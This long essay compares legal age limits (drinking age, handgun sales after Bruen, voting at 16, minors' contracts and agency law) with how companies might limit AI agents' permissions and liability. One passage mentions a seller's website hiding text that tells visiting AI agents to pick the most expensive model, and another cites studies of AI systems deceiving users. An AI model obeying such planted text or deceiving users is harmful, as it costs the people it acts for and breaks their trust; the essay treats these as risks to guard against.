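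New Zealand lowered its alcohol purchase age from 20 to 18 in 1999, and researchers disagree about the effect on crashes. Kypri and colleagues (2006) found that crash injuries among 18- and 19-year-olds rose relative to those among people in their early twenties. Boes and Stillman (2013), in *Does Changing the Legal Drinking Age Influence Youth Behaviour?*, found no increase in alcohol-related crashes, although more teenagers went to hospital because of alcohol. They also warn that comparing people just under and just over the legal age can be a misleading guide to the effects of changing it.

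Critics also argue that the limit leads young people to drink in secret. In 2008 more than a hundred American college presidents signed the Amethyst Initiative, which called for a new debate about the drinking age. They said that the existing age was not working and that a culture of secret binge drinking had developed, often off campus. The presidents knew their students, but they would hear about drunk students more easily than they would notice a reduction in crashes. On balance the evidence supports the view that a higher drinking age prevents some deaths among young adults, but it is much less certain how many it prevents and whether 21 is better than 20.

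### A limit on dealers

The federal handgun age is also 21, but it applies only to sales by licensed dealers. Under a 1968 law, these dealers may sell rifles and shotguns to anyone 18 or older but may not sell handguns to anyone under 21. *McCoy v. ATF* (4th Cir. 2025) notes that a dealer who willfully breaks this rule faces up to five years in prison, while the buyer faces no penalty under it. Vora's *Defending an Under-21 Firearm Ban Under the Second Amendment Two Step* points out that because the rule does not cover gifts or private sales, an eighteen-year-old may own a handgun and buy one from an unlicensed seller, unless state law is stricter.

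Congress's reason was the danger to other people. It found that easy access to handguns contributed to crime by juveniles and young adults, and it wanted to keep dealers from selling to the "emotionally immature". In *Gun Groups Applaud DOJ Opinion on Under-21 Handgun Sales*, Lickenbrock (2026) reports that people aged 18 to 20 commit gun homicides at three times the rate of people over 21. The figure comes from Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws. It is also a poor test of the age threshold because "people over 21" includes much older adults. Comparing twenty-year-olds with twenty-two-year-olds would be more useful.

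American courts, however, no longer decide gun cases by weighing such figures. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), judges must ask whether the text of the Second Amendment covers what a person wants to do. If it does, the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. The drinking age doesn't have to pass this test because there is no constitutional right to buy alcohol.

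### Were twenty-year-olds adults in 1791?

Three federal appeals courts applied the *Bruen* test to age limits in 2025 and disagreed. The Eleventh Circuit's case, *NRA v. Glass*, was then called *NRA v. Bondi*.

| | *Reese v. ATF* | *NRA v. Glass* | *McCoy v. ATF* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Fifth Circuit | Eleventh Circuit | Fourth Circuit |
| Decided | January 2025 | March 2025 | June 2025 |
| Law | Federal limit on dealers' handgun sales | Florida's minimum age of 21 for buying any gun | Federal limit on dealers' handgun sales |
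| Outcome | Unconstitutional | Constitutional | Constitutional |

The age of majority was 21 when the states ratified the Second Amendment in 1791. In *Reese*, the government argued that people aged 18 to 20 were minors then, could not vote, and so were not part of "the people" whose right to bear arms the amendment protects. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in an opinion included as an appendix to the Solicitor General's *Application for an Extension of Time* (2025), because it would also have excluded women, Black Americans and men without property, who could not vote in most states. The court added that the Constitution specifies an age when it requires one, as it does for members of Congress, and that teenagers have rights under the First and Fourth Amendments.

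The Fifth Circuit's main historical evidence was the Militia Act of 1792, which required free white men to enroll at eighteen and provide their own muskets. The judges thought it would be odd if men required by law to bring guns had no right to buy them. They gave little weight to state laws against selling guns to minors, because most dated from the second half of the nineteenth century.

The Fourth Circuit relied on the age of majority differently. It assumed that the four young plaintiffs in *McCoy* were part of "the people" and asked how easily someone their age could have bought a gun in the founding era. Under the common law, a person under 21 could generally back out of a contract. Most people bought on credit, and a shopkeeper who gave credit to a nineteen-year-old might never get paid. Cash was scarce, and a cash sale was also risky because the minor could demand the money back.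 In 1866, for example, a Connecticut court made a seller give a minor a full refund for a used gun. The Fourth Circuit concluded that merchants had good reason not to sell guns to minors, and that the 1968 law has a similar effect for a similar reason.

The plaintiffs replied that the old rule applied to minors, and people now stop being minors at eighteen. Florida's attorney general drew the same distinction in 1974 between a restriction based on status and one based on a particular age. The Fourth Circuit held that the contract rule was based on an age. It said the common law had no single age of majority for all purposes, because people could marry at twelve or fourteen and leave their belongings in a will at eighteen, but had to be 21 to leave land or make binding contracts.

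Both sides' historical arguments have weaknesses. Judge Heytens, who agreed with the outcome in *McCoy*, pointed out that sixteen-year-olds also served in founding-era militias, so the militia argument would give high school students a right to buy handguns. The majority added that the act told a man to "provide himself" with a gun, which he could do by borrowing his father's. Judge Quattlebaum wrote in dissent that a rule letting young people cancel contracts is not much like a ban on selling them guns. He has a point, because a shopkeeper could choose to risk a canceled sale under the old rule but can go to prison for making the sale under the 1968 law.

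Florida's law is broader than the federal one because it also covers rifles and shotguns. The legislature passed it after a gunman killed seventeen people at a high school in Parkland in 2018. The full Eleventh Circuit upheld it on grounds similar to those in *McCoy*, noting that minors in the founding era had little money of their own because their wages belonged to their parents.

### An unenforced law

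The Supreme Court has not settled the dispute. On June 30, 2026, it declined to hear five cases about age limits on guns, including *McCoy* and *Glass*. These refusals leave the lower-court rulings in place without endorsing them. According to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 7/6/2026* (2026), Justice Thomas would have heard one of the cases, and no justice explained the refusals. The government never asked the Court to review *Reese*, as GIFFORDS (2025), a gun safety group, complained. The *Reese* ruling applies only in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, according to Chung's *US Supreme Court turns away cases testing firearm age restrictions* (2026).

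The executive branch then reversed its position. On September 18, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) released a legal opinion that the federal limit is unconstitutional and that the department cannot lawfully prosecute dealers for selling handguns to law-abiding people aged 18 to 20. Assistant Attorney General Gaiser argued that people this age belong to the political community in nearly every other way, since they can vote, sit on juries, be drafted and receive adult punishments. On this reasoning, adulthood comes with the right to buy a handgun, and the government has to justify any exception.

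The law is still in force. *DOJ won't enforce handgun ban for 18- to 20-year-olds* (Pantazi, 2026) reported that the opinion does not bind judges and leaves open whether the federal firearms agency, the ATF, can still take administrative action against dealers. The ATF's guidance to dealers still included the age limit that day, and even the Firearms Policy Coalition, a plaintiff in *Reese*, was not yet telling dealers to start selling. In November, gun-rights groups were still in court over *Reese* and challenging the non-enforcement policy, according to *Why Gun Rights Groups Aren't Taking Yes for an Answer* (Edwards, 2026). Their caution makes sense because a later administration could withdraw the opinion after dealers had made sales they could not reverse.

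### Actions to keep back from a trusted agent

A company can trust an AI agent with nearly all of its office work and still withhold permission for a few actions. Suppose an agent has handled a firm's email, calendar and invoices for a year without serious mistakes. The firm might still require a person to approve any change to a supplier's bank details, because one error could send a large payment to a thief. The agent's record with invoices is also weak evidence of how it would handle a request forged in a supplier's name.

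The company should have a reason for each limit it places on an agent, because a limit that serves no purpose prevents useful work and tempts employees to work around it. The company does not need a precedent from 1791, because an agent has no constitutional right to any permission.

Protecting the agent from itself is unlikely to be that reason. Part of the case for a drinking age is that alcohol harms the drinker, and software has no clear equivalent of liver disease or a drunken fall. A company might stop an agent from deleting its own memory, but mainly to protect the people who rely on that memory. The case for protecting others applies to agents much better. A supplier's customers never agreed to let someone else's agent handle their data, just as a pedestrian never agreed to share the road with a drunk driver. A company that wants to know whether a limit works should therefore count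 the harm to outsiders as well as its own losses.

The limit also has to cover the action, not just the usual way of doing it. A nineteen-year-old whom a dealer turns away can often buy the same handgun from a private seller. Likewise, an agent without access to the payment system may be able to make a payment through the bank's website in a browser where an employee is still logged in. Limits that vary from place to place cause a similar problem. Teenagers once drove to the state with the lower drinking age. If one department's agent is not allowed to send customer records abroad and another's is, an employee in a hurry will give the job to the second.

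## Voting at 16: can one permission be granted without general adulthood?

Campaigners for voting at 16 want to give one permission to people who would still be minors in other respects, whereas the drinking age withholds one from people who are already adults. Vote16USA, a campaign run by the American group Generation Citizen, argued in 2020 that lawmakers should set each age limit according to what is best for that activity. It pointed to the different ages for driving and drinking and wrote that "each should be considered on its own merits."

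In *More Than the Vote*, Silbaugh (2020), a law professor at Boston University, quotes that passage to dispute it. She accepts that 16-year-olds are capable of voting and that letting them vote would probably raise turnout. But she argues that voting, unlike driving, is so closely connected with adulthood that lowering the voting age will probably lower the age of majority too, whatever the campaigners intend.

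So far, American campaigners have won only local changes. In 2013, Takoma Park, Maryland, became the first U.S. city to lower its voting age to 16. Berkeley, California, later approved the change for school board elections only.

### Calm judgment before self-control

The case for treating voting separately rests on psychology. Hamilton defines competence to vote as the ability to gather information, process it, and make and justify a decision. She requires only adequate competence, because many adult voters are neither well informed nor rational. She argues that people reliably have these abilities by fifteen or sixteen, but that adolescents use them less well under stress, strong emotion, time pressure or the influence of friends. These conditions are more of a problem for driving than for voting, since a new driver may have two seconds to react with friends in the car, while a voter has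 weeks to think and marks the ballot alone.

Icenogle and colleagues (2019) later examined this gap in more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. They compared cognitive ability with psychosocial maturity, which includes controlling impulses, thinking about the future and resisting peer pressure. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* reports from their results that people reached adult cognitive ability at about 16 but psychosocial maturity only in their twenties. An earlier study of more than 900 people in the same age range, which looked at abilities such as memory and logical reasoning, found the same pattern.

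The gap appeared in eleven countries, so American schools or parents probably don't cause it. But none of this research measured voting. A sixteen-year-old who matches adults on a memory test may still know less about taxes or pensions, and may be better or worse at spotting a dishonest candidate.

Newer research puts the end of development somewhat later. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) studied executive function, the mental abilities people use to control their attention and behavior. The review *Mapping the Relationship Between Core Executive Functions and Mind Wandering* describes a large study of people aged 8 to 35, which found that these abilities improved quickly between 10 and 15 and leveled off between 18 and 20. This does not contradict Icenogle and colleagues outright, because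 executive function includes self-control as well as reasoning. The review also reports that adults aged 18 to 29 had better working memory and impulse control than adolescents aged 10 to 17, but this comparison is of little use for setting a voting age because it groups ten-year-olds with seventeen-year-olds.

The abilities also reorganize as people grow. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function* reports on Chinese adolescents followed between the ages of 10 and 18. From 11 to about 15, suppressing impulses, switching between tasks and updating working memory were three separate abilities. After that, suppressing and switching merged into one. A single "age of cognitive maturity" therefore depends partly on which abilities a researcher measures. Psychology provides good evidence for setting different ages for different activities, but it can't show that the right voting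 age is 16 rather than 17.

Silbaugh instead replies that teenagers show this calm judgment in a world that shields them. Parents can stop military recruiters from contacting a child under 18, for example, and the Federal Trade Commission treats marketing nicotine to minors as an unfair trade practice. Legislators would find it much harder to shield sixteen-year-old voters from political campaigns, because the Constitution protects campaign speech more strongly than any other kind. Some states, including California and Colorado, already withhold a preregistered voter's records from campaigns until the voter turns 18.

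This is a serious problem for Hamilton's argument, because she relies on voting being free of pressure, and letting 16-year-olds vote would give campaigns a reason to pressure them. The size of the effect is unclear, though. Silbaugh notes that campaigns already try to reach teenagers, and adults are easy to manipulate too.

### A status and its exceptions

Silbaugh describes an age of license as an exception added to the status of a minor. A sixteen-year-old with a driver's license keeps everything else that comes with being a minor, including the right to her parents' financial support. Adulthood replaces the whole status, so an eighteen-year-old also loses the right to have her parents house her and the protection of the juvenile courts. People celebrate their first legal drink but seldom notice these other changes, which Silbaugh thinks leads them to overestimate the exceptions.

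Being a minor also limits what others may do to a teenager. Federal law bars employers from hiring anyone under 18 for roofing or excavation work. In most states that have considered the question, a ski resort or skate park cannot hold a minor to a waiver of the right to sue. These businesses have an interest in ending such rules, and Silbaugh expects them to cite voting at 16 as an argument. A lender could argue that someone old enough to vote is old enough for a credit card, and a prosecutor could make the same argument for trying a teenager in adult court.

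### After the Twenty-Sixth Amendment

Her main evidence is what happened the last time the American voting age fell. In 1942, Congress lowered the draft age from 21 to 18. On the day it approved the change, a member proposed a constitutional amendment to lower the voting age as well. Supporters of a lower voting age, whose slogan was "old enough to fight, old enough to vote," finally succeeded during the Vietnam War. In 1971, the states ratified the Twenty-Sixth Amendment, which forbids them to deny citizens aged 18 or older the vote because of their age.

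The amendment did not change the age of majority, though one member of Congress had tried and failed to add a provision lowering it. The states then lowered it themselves. Forty-four made 18 the presumptive age of majority, Silbaugh counts five at 19, and Mississippi stayed at 21. People aged 18 to 20 lost the right to parental support and foster care, which hardly anyone had discussed during the voting debate.

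Silbaugh finds a slower version of the same process after women won the vote. Nevada gave women the vote before the Nineteenth Amendment did so nationally in 1920, and in 1918 the state's supreme court held that the right to serve on grand juries came with the right to vote. Courts in several other states reasoned similarly, although federal courts eventually rejected the link between voting and jury service. Many suffragists openly wanted general equality, so this is a weaker precedent for a campaign that says it wants only the vote.

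The events of the 1970s are better evidence because so many states acted so quickly without being required to, but the vote may not have been the cause. Britain lowered both its voting age and its age of majority to 18 in 1969, through separate acts, so a general change in how people saw eighteen-year-olds may explain both reforms in both countries. The draft is also an awkward case for Silbaugh, who treats it as the first step toward a lower age of majority. For 29 years, the army could conscript men at 18 while most states still treated them as minors.

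Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, wanted to keep the voting age separate from the age of military service. He argued in 1954 that generals wanted eighteen-year-olds because they were easier to mold and quicker to obey, and that these are bad qualities in a voter. His point applies to permissions in general, since a quality that suits someone to one task can be a defect in another.

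Legislators can also separate permissions again. The states that had lowered their drinking ages raised them again, though this took more than a decade. Child welfare advocates have campaigned to extend foster care to 21, but that change is unfinished.

### Places that lowered only the voting age

Austria has let sixteen-year-olds vote in national elections since 2007, and its age of majority is still 18. Most American states lowered their age of majority to match the voting age within a few years, but Austria has not done so in nineteen. According to Westminster Brief's *Representation of the People Bill*, Wales lowered the voting age to 16 for elections to the Senedd, its parliament, and people there still become adults at 18. Scotland also lets sixteen-year-olds vote but is a less useful test, because sixteen-year-olds there could make most contracts before they could vote.

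These cases show that gaining the vote does not automatically make someone a legal adult. They may differ from the American case because most sixteen-year-olds live at home and go to school, so ending their parents' duty to support them would cause obvious hardship. In 1971, many Americans aged 19 or 20 were already working or in the army.

The effects on turnout are encouraging but limited. Silbaugh cites a study by Zeglovits and Aichholzer (2014), which put turnout in Vienna at 64.2 percent among 16- and 17-year-olds and 56.3 percent among 18- to 20-year-olds. Older teenagers are often moving out of their parents' homes, which may explain part of the difference. The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026) concludes that work on awareness and registration in Wales needed to start earlier, partly because young people are often taking exams at election time. The society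 campaigns for votes at 16, so it has little reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

Nineteen years may also be too short to rule out slow pressure on other age limits. In Britain people could vote at 18 from 1969, but the minimum age for candidates stayed at 21 until a 2006 law lowered it to 18. Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) records David Simmonds, a Conservative MP who first won a council seat under the old rule, telling a parliamentary committee in March 2026 that the government had come to accept that the two ages were inconsistent. If he is right, the lower voting age did serve as a precedent for lowering the candidacy age, but the change took 37 years.

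### The British bill

The United Kingdom is close to lowering the voting age to 16 for all its elections, which would give the vote to about 1.7 million more people. The House of Commons held its final vote on the Representation of the People Bill on September 2, 2026, according to Ayes and Noes' *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). The bill was still in committee in the House of Lords at the start of December, and UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* lists further sittings for December 9, 14 and 16.

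In the Commons committee, the Conservative MP Paul Holmes proposed delaying the change until the government had explained why the voting age should differ from the age of majority. The minister, Samantha Dixon, replied that the question was whether 16 is the right age for voting, and that what else a person can do at 16 was irrelevant. Vote16USA makes nearly the same argument. Holmes called the government inconsistent because it was also raising the minimum ages for buying knives, fireworks and cigarettes and for cosmetic procedures. But this combination is evidence against Silbaugh's prediction, because lawmakers were strengthening the protection of minors while lowering the voting age.

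Within elections, the new permission does bring others with it. Dixon said that once sixteen-year-olds have the vote, they should have the same rights as other electors. The bill would produce these ages:

| | Minimum age |
|---|---|
| Registering to vote | 14 |
| Voting | 16 |
| Signing a petition to recall an MP | 16 |
| Making a political donation | 16 |
| Standing for the House of Commons | 18 |
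| Age of majority | 18 |

The rule on political donations shows how a permission can extend to new people without anyone choosing to extend it. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026) explains that current law lets anyone on an electoral register donate, including people who have registered before they are old enough to vote. Lowering the registration age to 14 would therefore have let fourteen-year-olds give money to political parties. The government wrote an exception into the bill, on the practical ground that nobody could verify that these children were eligible donors because it plans to keep their records private.

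Holmes also asked why someone fit to elect an MP is not fit to be one. Sam Rushworth, a Labour MP, answered that one vote is "one grain of sand on the beach", while a representative has a different role. His answer is about power more than maturity. A single vote rarely changes who wins, but a foolish legislator can do damage for years, so a higher threshold for candidates makes sense even if voting and serving call for the same abilities.

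Opponents in the Lords have used the gap as an argument against the bill. One amendment in UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), by Lord Udny-Lister, would keep the voting age for the Commons at 18 to match the age for candidates, and another would require a referendum. Baroness Coffey and Baroness Fox proposed replacing 16 with 17 to make the government explain its choice. The precedent argument can therefore be used to widen one permission or to refuse another.

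The people who set the voting age also have an unusually direct interest in it. Llewelyn (2026), in *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age*, reports the charge that ministers were "gerrymandering the franchise". Holmes said that Labour hoped to gain votes, but added that recent polls showed sixteen-year-olds preferring other parties. Politicians who keep the age at 18 may also be protecting their own seats, and no independent examiner is involved in the decision. Mistakes are also hard to correct for individual voters, because nobody loses the vote for using it badly.

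### How an agent's permissions could widen

This history suggests that an AI agent's narrow permissions will tend to widen through precedent, convenience or expectation, even if nobody decides to give it general autonomy. Companies can test this claim.

Suppose a firm lets an agent pay invoices of up to $500. A manager asks why it can't also issue refunds of up to $500, since the sums are the same. This is the argument from precedent, but customers lie about refunds in ways that suppliers seldom lie about invoices. Next, an administrator adds the agent to the finance department's user group because that is quicker than writing a separate rule. This also lets the agent read payroll records, just as putting fourteen-year-olds on the electoral register would have let them make donations. Meanwhile, staff get used to the agent handling payments and start sending it unusual ones they would once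 have checked themselves.

To test the claim, a company could list an agent's permissions on its first day and again six months later. For each permission added, it would record whether someone had first tested the agent on the new task or had just pointed to something the agent was already doing. A longer list alone would be weak evidence, because a company may deliberately give more work to an agent that has done well. The claim would fail if the permissions stayed about the same, or if nearly every addition followed a test of the new task. The company would also need to count unusual requests separately, since people may rely on a permission more while its wording stays the same. Usage logs from coding agents could supply some of this evidence.

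Widening could happen much faster with agents than it did with voters. Lowering the age of majority took acts of state legislatures, whereas one administrator can change an agent's access in a minute. But widening is also easier to catch in software, because a program can list everything a group is able to do before an administrator adds an agent to it. Permissions can also expire after a fixed period, so that someone has to ask for them again. A useful experiment would compare agents whose permissions expire with agents whose permissions last until someone removes them.

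Voting is a poor model for most of an agent's permissions because it is a right of membership. Hamilton requires a voter to have a continuing connection to the political community as well as competence. A visiting professor of politics cannot vote in her host country's elections, although citizens who know far less about politics can. An agent would likewise have no claim to a vote, even if it scored perfectly on a test of political knowledge. It might still handle a member's vote, for instance by submitting a shareholder's choices before a company's annual meeting. The vote would remain the shareholder's, and the agent would need permission only to deliver it.

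## Contracts: how the law gives minors and agents limited authority

An AI agent that delivers a shareholder's vote or buys printer paper with a company's money uses a power that belongs to someone else. The law has long had rules for people who act on another's behalf. It has separate rules for minors who make their own agreements, and some of those also set limits by activity or amount of money.

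### A contract that binds only the adult

The common-law rule that lets minors back out of contracts still applies in most of the United States. A sixteen-year-old who buys a used motorcycle can return it, get his money back and owe nothing more. Lawyers call this "disaffirming" the contract, as SAALCK's *Capacity* explains. Raritan Valley Community College's *Capacity* reports that fewer than half the states, including New Jersey, make the minor return everything he received or its value. In other states, the seller may have to accept a damaged motorcycle and still refund the price.

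*Transactions of Minors in English and German Law* (Brunold, 2022) concludes that a minor's contract is generally valid in English law, but that the adult cannot enforce it against the minor. A minor who has already paid cannot recover the money merely because he was underage, but he can hold the adult to the bargain. In *Warwick v Bruce* (1813), a minor agreed to buy all the potatoes in a plot of land and paid nearly half the price. The seller then took many of them for himself, and the minor successfully sued him.

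These rules are meant to protect minors from other people. An old treatise reproduced in Chest of Books' *Infants* points out that minors have legal capacity, since they can enforce their contracts if they choose. The law lets them back out because it presumes they cannot yet look after their own interests. Unlike a minimum driving age, the contract rule protects teenagers at the expense of others, including honest sellers.

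Sellers respond by refusing to deal with minors, as gun merchants in the founding era apparently did. Such refusals could leave a teenager without food or housing, so the main exception covers "necessaries". The California Supreme Court described a state law that kept minors from canceling a contract to pay the reasonable value of things they needed for support, if they were not in the care of a parent or guardian able to provide for them. LawShelf's *Contracts of Minors* gives the example of a married minor who lied about his age to borrow money for a house and later wanted his payments back. The court held him to the mortgage because housing is a necessary. Many states now also count property and services that help a young person earn a living as necessaries.

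English law makes a similar exception for employment. According to *Capacity* (Oxford University Press, 2022), employment contracts bind minors, and once they reach majority, they can ratify, or formally accept, a contract that did not bind them before.

### Pocket money, a business and a job

German law gives parents much more control, but lets them pass some of it to the child, one activity at a time. Sections 104 to 113 of the Civil Code, which Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English translation, cover minors' contracts. A child under seven cannot make any contract. Brunold notes that a six-year-old can't legally buy sweets or even accept them as a gift.

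From seven to seventeen, a minor has "limited capacity" and needs a parent's consent for anything that is not purely a legal benefit. She can accept a gift alone, but she needs consent to buy a bicycle, even at a tenth of its value, because she would owe the price. If she agrees to buy it without consent, the contract has no effect unless her parents approve it. If the seller asks them to decide and they do not answer within two weeks, they are treated as having refused.

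Three sections of the code let a minor do more without asking each time:

| | Pocket money (section 110) | Running a business (section 112) | Taking a job (section 113) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission | Parent, or someone else with the parent's approval | Parent and family court | Parent |
| What it covers | Purchases the minor actually pays for with money given for that purpose or to spend freely | Transactions that the business involves | Starting, doing and leaving that kind of job |
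| How it ends | The money runs out | Parent revokes it with the court's approval | Parent revokes or restricts it |

The pocket-money rule limits a minor's losses without requiring anyone to supervise her. A purchase takes effect only once she has paid, so she can lose what her parents gave her but cannot go into debt. The other two sections give her an adult's full capacity within one field, though some transactions there still need the court's separate approval. Brunold's main example is borrowing, and he thinks the need for approval makes it hard for a minor to run a substantial business.

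The rules on withdrawal also differ. A parent can withdraw permission for a job without the court but needs the court's approval to withdraw permission for a business, perhaps because customers and suppliers have come to rely on it. In case of doubt, permission for one job also covers others of the same kind. A parent who agrees to a summer job at one café may therefore have agreed to a job at the next café too, unless she makes clear that she hasn't.

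Under German law, parents can also consent in advance to a group of purchases, such as those a child makes on a trip. According to Brunold, the consent must not be so broad that it gives the child an adult's capacity, even in one area of life. To grant that much, parents must use the law's sections on businesses and jobs.

None of these permissions requires the minor to pass a test. The law relies on the judgment of parents and, for a business, of a court, because they know the child or can find out about her. The code is a good model for writing limited permissions, but it does not show how well young people manage the money.

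### Acting for someone else

A minor who runs a business makes contracts for herself, whereas an agent in the legal sense makes them for a principal. A contract within the agent's authority binds the principal directly.

Lawyers traditionally divide agents by how much they may do. A special agent has authority for one transaction or a few separate ones, like a neighbor you ask to sell your car. A general agent has continuing authority over a type of business, like a company's purchasing manager. That authority is still limited to that type of business, so a purchasing manager can't sell the company's factory.

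An agent has "actual authority" to do something if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to do it. She has "apparent authority" if something the principal has said or done leads the other party to reasonably believe she may do it. Suppose a company tells its purchasing manager to stop buying laptops but does not tell the supplier. The manager no longer has actual authority to buy them, but the supplier can probably hold the company to her next order. The supplier would have a weaker case against someone who had sent a neighbor to buy a single laptop, because people don't usually expect a neighbor to have ongoing authority.

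A minor can be an agent. A sixteen-year-old who works in an electronics shop can sell a customer a $900 television, although she could cancel the contract if she bought the same television for herself. The sale is between the shop and the customer, so the employee owes nothing under it and needs no protection from it. The owner who chose to employ her takes the risk that she makes a bad bargain.

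The German code has the same rule in section 165 (in another translation, the University of Texas School of Law's *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*). Under the code, if an agent exceeds her authority and the principal refuses to approve the contract, an adult agent may have to perform it herself or pay compensation. A minor is not liable unless she was acting as an agent with her parents' consent.

The law therefore lets a person have the power to act for others without the capacity to take on obligations. It does not yet treat software this way, though the description seems to fit AI agents well. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) considers them under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American case law. Under the Restatement, an agent must be a person or an organization that can have rights and obligations, which includes children but not programs. The Restatement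 describes programs as instruments of their users, but only "at present", and Kolt cites scholars who disagree about whether that should change.

### Who pays for a $5,000 order?

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to buy office supplies for up to $500, and the agent orders $5,000 of equipment. The seller did not know about the limit. The result depends on what the law takes the AI agent to be:

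| The AI agent is treated like | Does the contract bind the company? | Who bears the loss at first? |
|---|---|---|
| A minor buying for itself | No, unless the company approves the order | The seller |
| A special agent | Only if the company led the seller to believe that the agent had authority, or approves the order later | The company if the contract binds it, otherwise the seller |
| A tool | Usually yes | The company |

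If the law treated the AI agent like a minor, the company would be in the parent's position. Brunold describes a close German parallel, in which parents tell a bicycle shop that their child may buy a bicycle and later tell only the child that it must cost no more than €300. A more expensive sale is invalid even if the shop honestly believed there was no limit, though some German scholars have proposed a way to protect the shop. By the same reasoning, the company could refuse the $5,000 order or not answer the seller for two weeks.

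That outcome is too generous to the company. German law gives this protection to children because a bad purchase could cost them their own money, but an AI agent has no money to lose. The company chose the agent, wrote its instructions and gave it the ability to place orders. If companies could cancel any purchase their software made, sellers would have to confirm every order with a human, which would defeat the purpose of using the agent.

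If the law treated the AI agent like a special agent, the $500 limit would define its actual authority, and the dispute would be about what the seller could reasonably believe. If the company had given the agent an account with a $10,000 credit line and had paid for large orders before, the seller would have a strong case. If the account were new and had no earlier orders, the company would have a better chance of avoiding the contract, though it could still bind itself by keeping and using the equipment. A human agent who exceeded the limit might have to compensate whichever side lost, but an AI agent has no money to pay compensation.

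If the AI agent is a tool, as American law generally treats it now, the company has in effect placed the order itself and would have to pay unless it could rely on the law of mistake. German law compromises by letting a person cancel an order that a messenger or device transmitted wrongly, as long as she acts promptly and compensates the other side for relying on it. If the seller had spent $200 on packing and delivery, the company would owe about $200 instead of $5,000. It would owe nothing if the seller knew about the error or should have noticed it.

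It is unclear whether that rule would cover an AI agent. An agent that decides the office needs a better copier has not garbled a message the way a fax machine does when it turns $500 into $5,000, because nobody gave the agent an order for a copier to transmit. Still, the compromise seems fairer than making either side bear the whole $5,000, and a legislature could extend it to AI agents without deciding whether they are persons.

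The seller's behavior should also matter. If its website contained hidden text instructing visiting AI agents to choose the most expensive model, the company using the agent would resemble a minor exploited by an adult and would have a much stronger claim to cancel the contract. The protective purpose of minority fits AI agents well only in this situation, although the company is the party that needs protection.

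### Where agency law stops fitting

Kolt uses agency law to identify what can go wrong when somebody delegates work to AI agents, but does not argue that courts should apply it to them directly. Parts of that law fit AI agents closely. For example, the difference between permission and capability also applies to people in positions of trust, as the legal scholar Tamar Frankel observed in work that Kolt quotes.

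No instruction covers everything, so the Restatement requires an agent to interpret instructions reasonably, in light of what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask. If delivery charges would push an order of office supplies over the spending limit, to $512, a sensible employee would check with her manager or remove a box of pens. Kolt suggests that AI agents trained to be uncertain about their principals' goals would be more likely to ask, though frequent questions would reduce the benefit of delegating. Agency law also has rules on loyalty, on what an agent must tell the principal, and on when it may pass work to others.

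Agency law fits AI agents less well when it comes to enforcing these rules. An employee who spends $5,000 instead of the authorized $500 may lose a bonus, a job or a reputation. Kolt argues that such incentives do not readily work on software, which does not by default care about money or freedom. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that programming an AI to care about its own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve. Kolt adds that harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence, which bonuses cannot fix, rather than disloyalty, but he also cites studies in which AI systems deceived their users.

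Monitoring is hard too when an agent works faster than people can follow or does work they can't easily judge. Using other AI agents as monitors helps with speed, but they may have the same weaknesses. The difficulty also depends on the instruction. A simple program can check whether an order exceeds $500, but checking whether a supplier is reliable requires judgment. Software is easier to monitor than employees in one way, because it can keep a detailed record of everything it does.

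### Moving liability to developers

A company that has paid for the $5,000 order may want to recover the money from whoever built the AI agent. Ordinary agency law is a poor guide to whether it should succeed. Oliver notes that a principal is less likely to be liable for harm when the agent is more independent, so companies could reduce their liability by failing to control their AI agents. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The Restatement already makes principals liable for harm caused by their own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests that a similar rule could apply to companies that design and deploy AI agents.

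Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest levels, an AI agent does narrow tasks under close supervision and the user remains mostly liable. Developers begin to take on responsibility at levels three and four, and they bear more of it at level five, where the agent decides and acts with little human involvement. The proposal is modeled on British law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the car from liability for how it drives itself. Insurers pay victims quickly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

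Interface acknowledges several weaknesses in the comparison. Britain requires the state to authorize a self-driving car before it goes on the road, but AI agents need no such approval, so users bear more responsibility for choosing carefully. The British law was also too new to have shown whether it works. And if less control always meant less liability, people might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly, believing someone else would pay. Interface therefore wants neither users nor developers to escape liability completely.

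A bigger problem is that the user often chooses the level of autonomy. If the company in the example had turned off human approval for each purchase, it would have raised the agent's autonomy and, on a simple reading of the scale, moved part of the bill to the developer. A better test is who could most easily have enforced the $500 limit. The developer should pay if it sold a spending control that failed, and the company should pay if it wrote "up to $500" in its instructions and then gave the agent a credit card with a $20,000 limit.

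### Authority instead of age

Limited authority describes an AI agent's permissions better than any age does. A principal can set authority for one agent, one task and one sum, and can usually withdraw it within a day, whereas an age applies to a whole group of people and changes only with time. The agent does not have to be an adult, or ready for anything beyond the task. Under the German rules on businesses and jobs, for example, a minor can have full powers within one field.

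But having authority doesn't show that an agent is competent. A teenager must pass a driving test before she drives alone, whereas a principal can appoint almost anyone as an agent, including someone who will do the job badly. A company that authorizes an AI agent to make purchases still needs another way to find out whether the agent buys sensibly. It is also hard for outsiders to see what authority an agent has, so the seller in the example could end up in court over a limit it had never heard of.

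The pocket-money rule suggests a way to avoid that dispute. A company can give the AI agent a prepaid card with $500 on it and no means of buying on credit. A $5,000 order would then fail, and neither side would need to argue about what the seller believed. A fixed balance is safer than a limit of $500 per order, which would not stop the agent from placing ten orders. The agent could still spend the whole $500 on the wrong toner, but the company would know in advance the most it could lose on purchases.

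## Prescriptions: Utah's permits for medical AI

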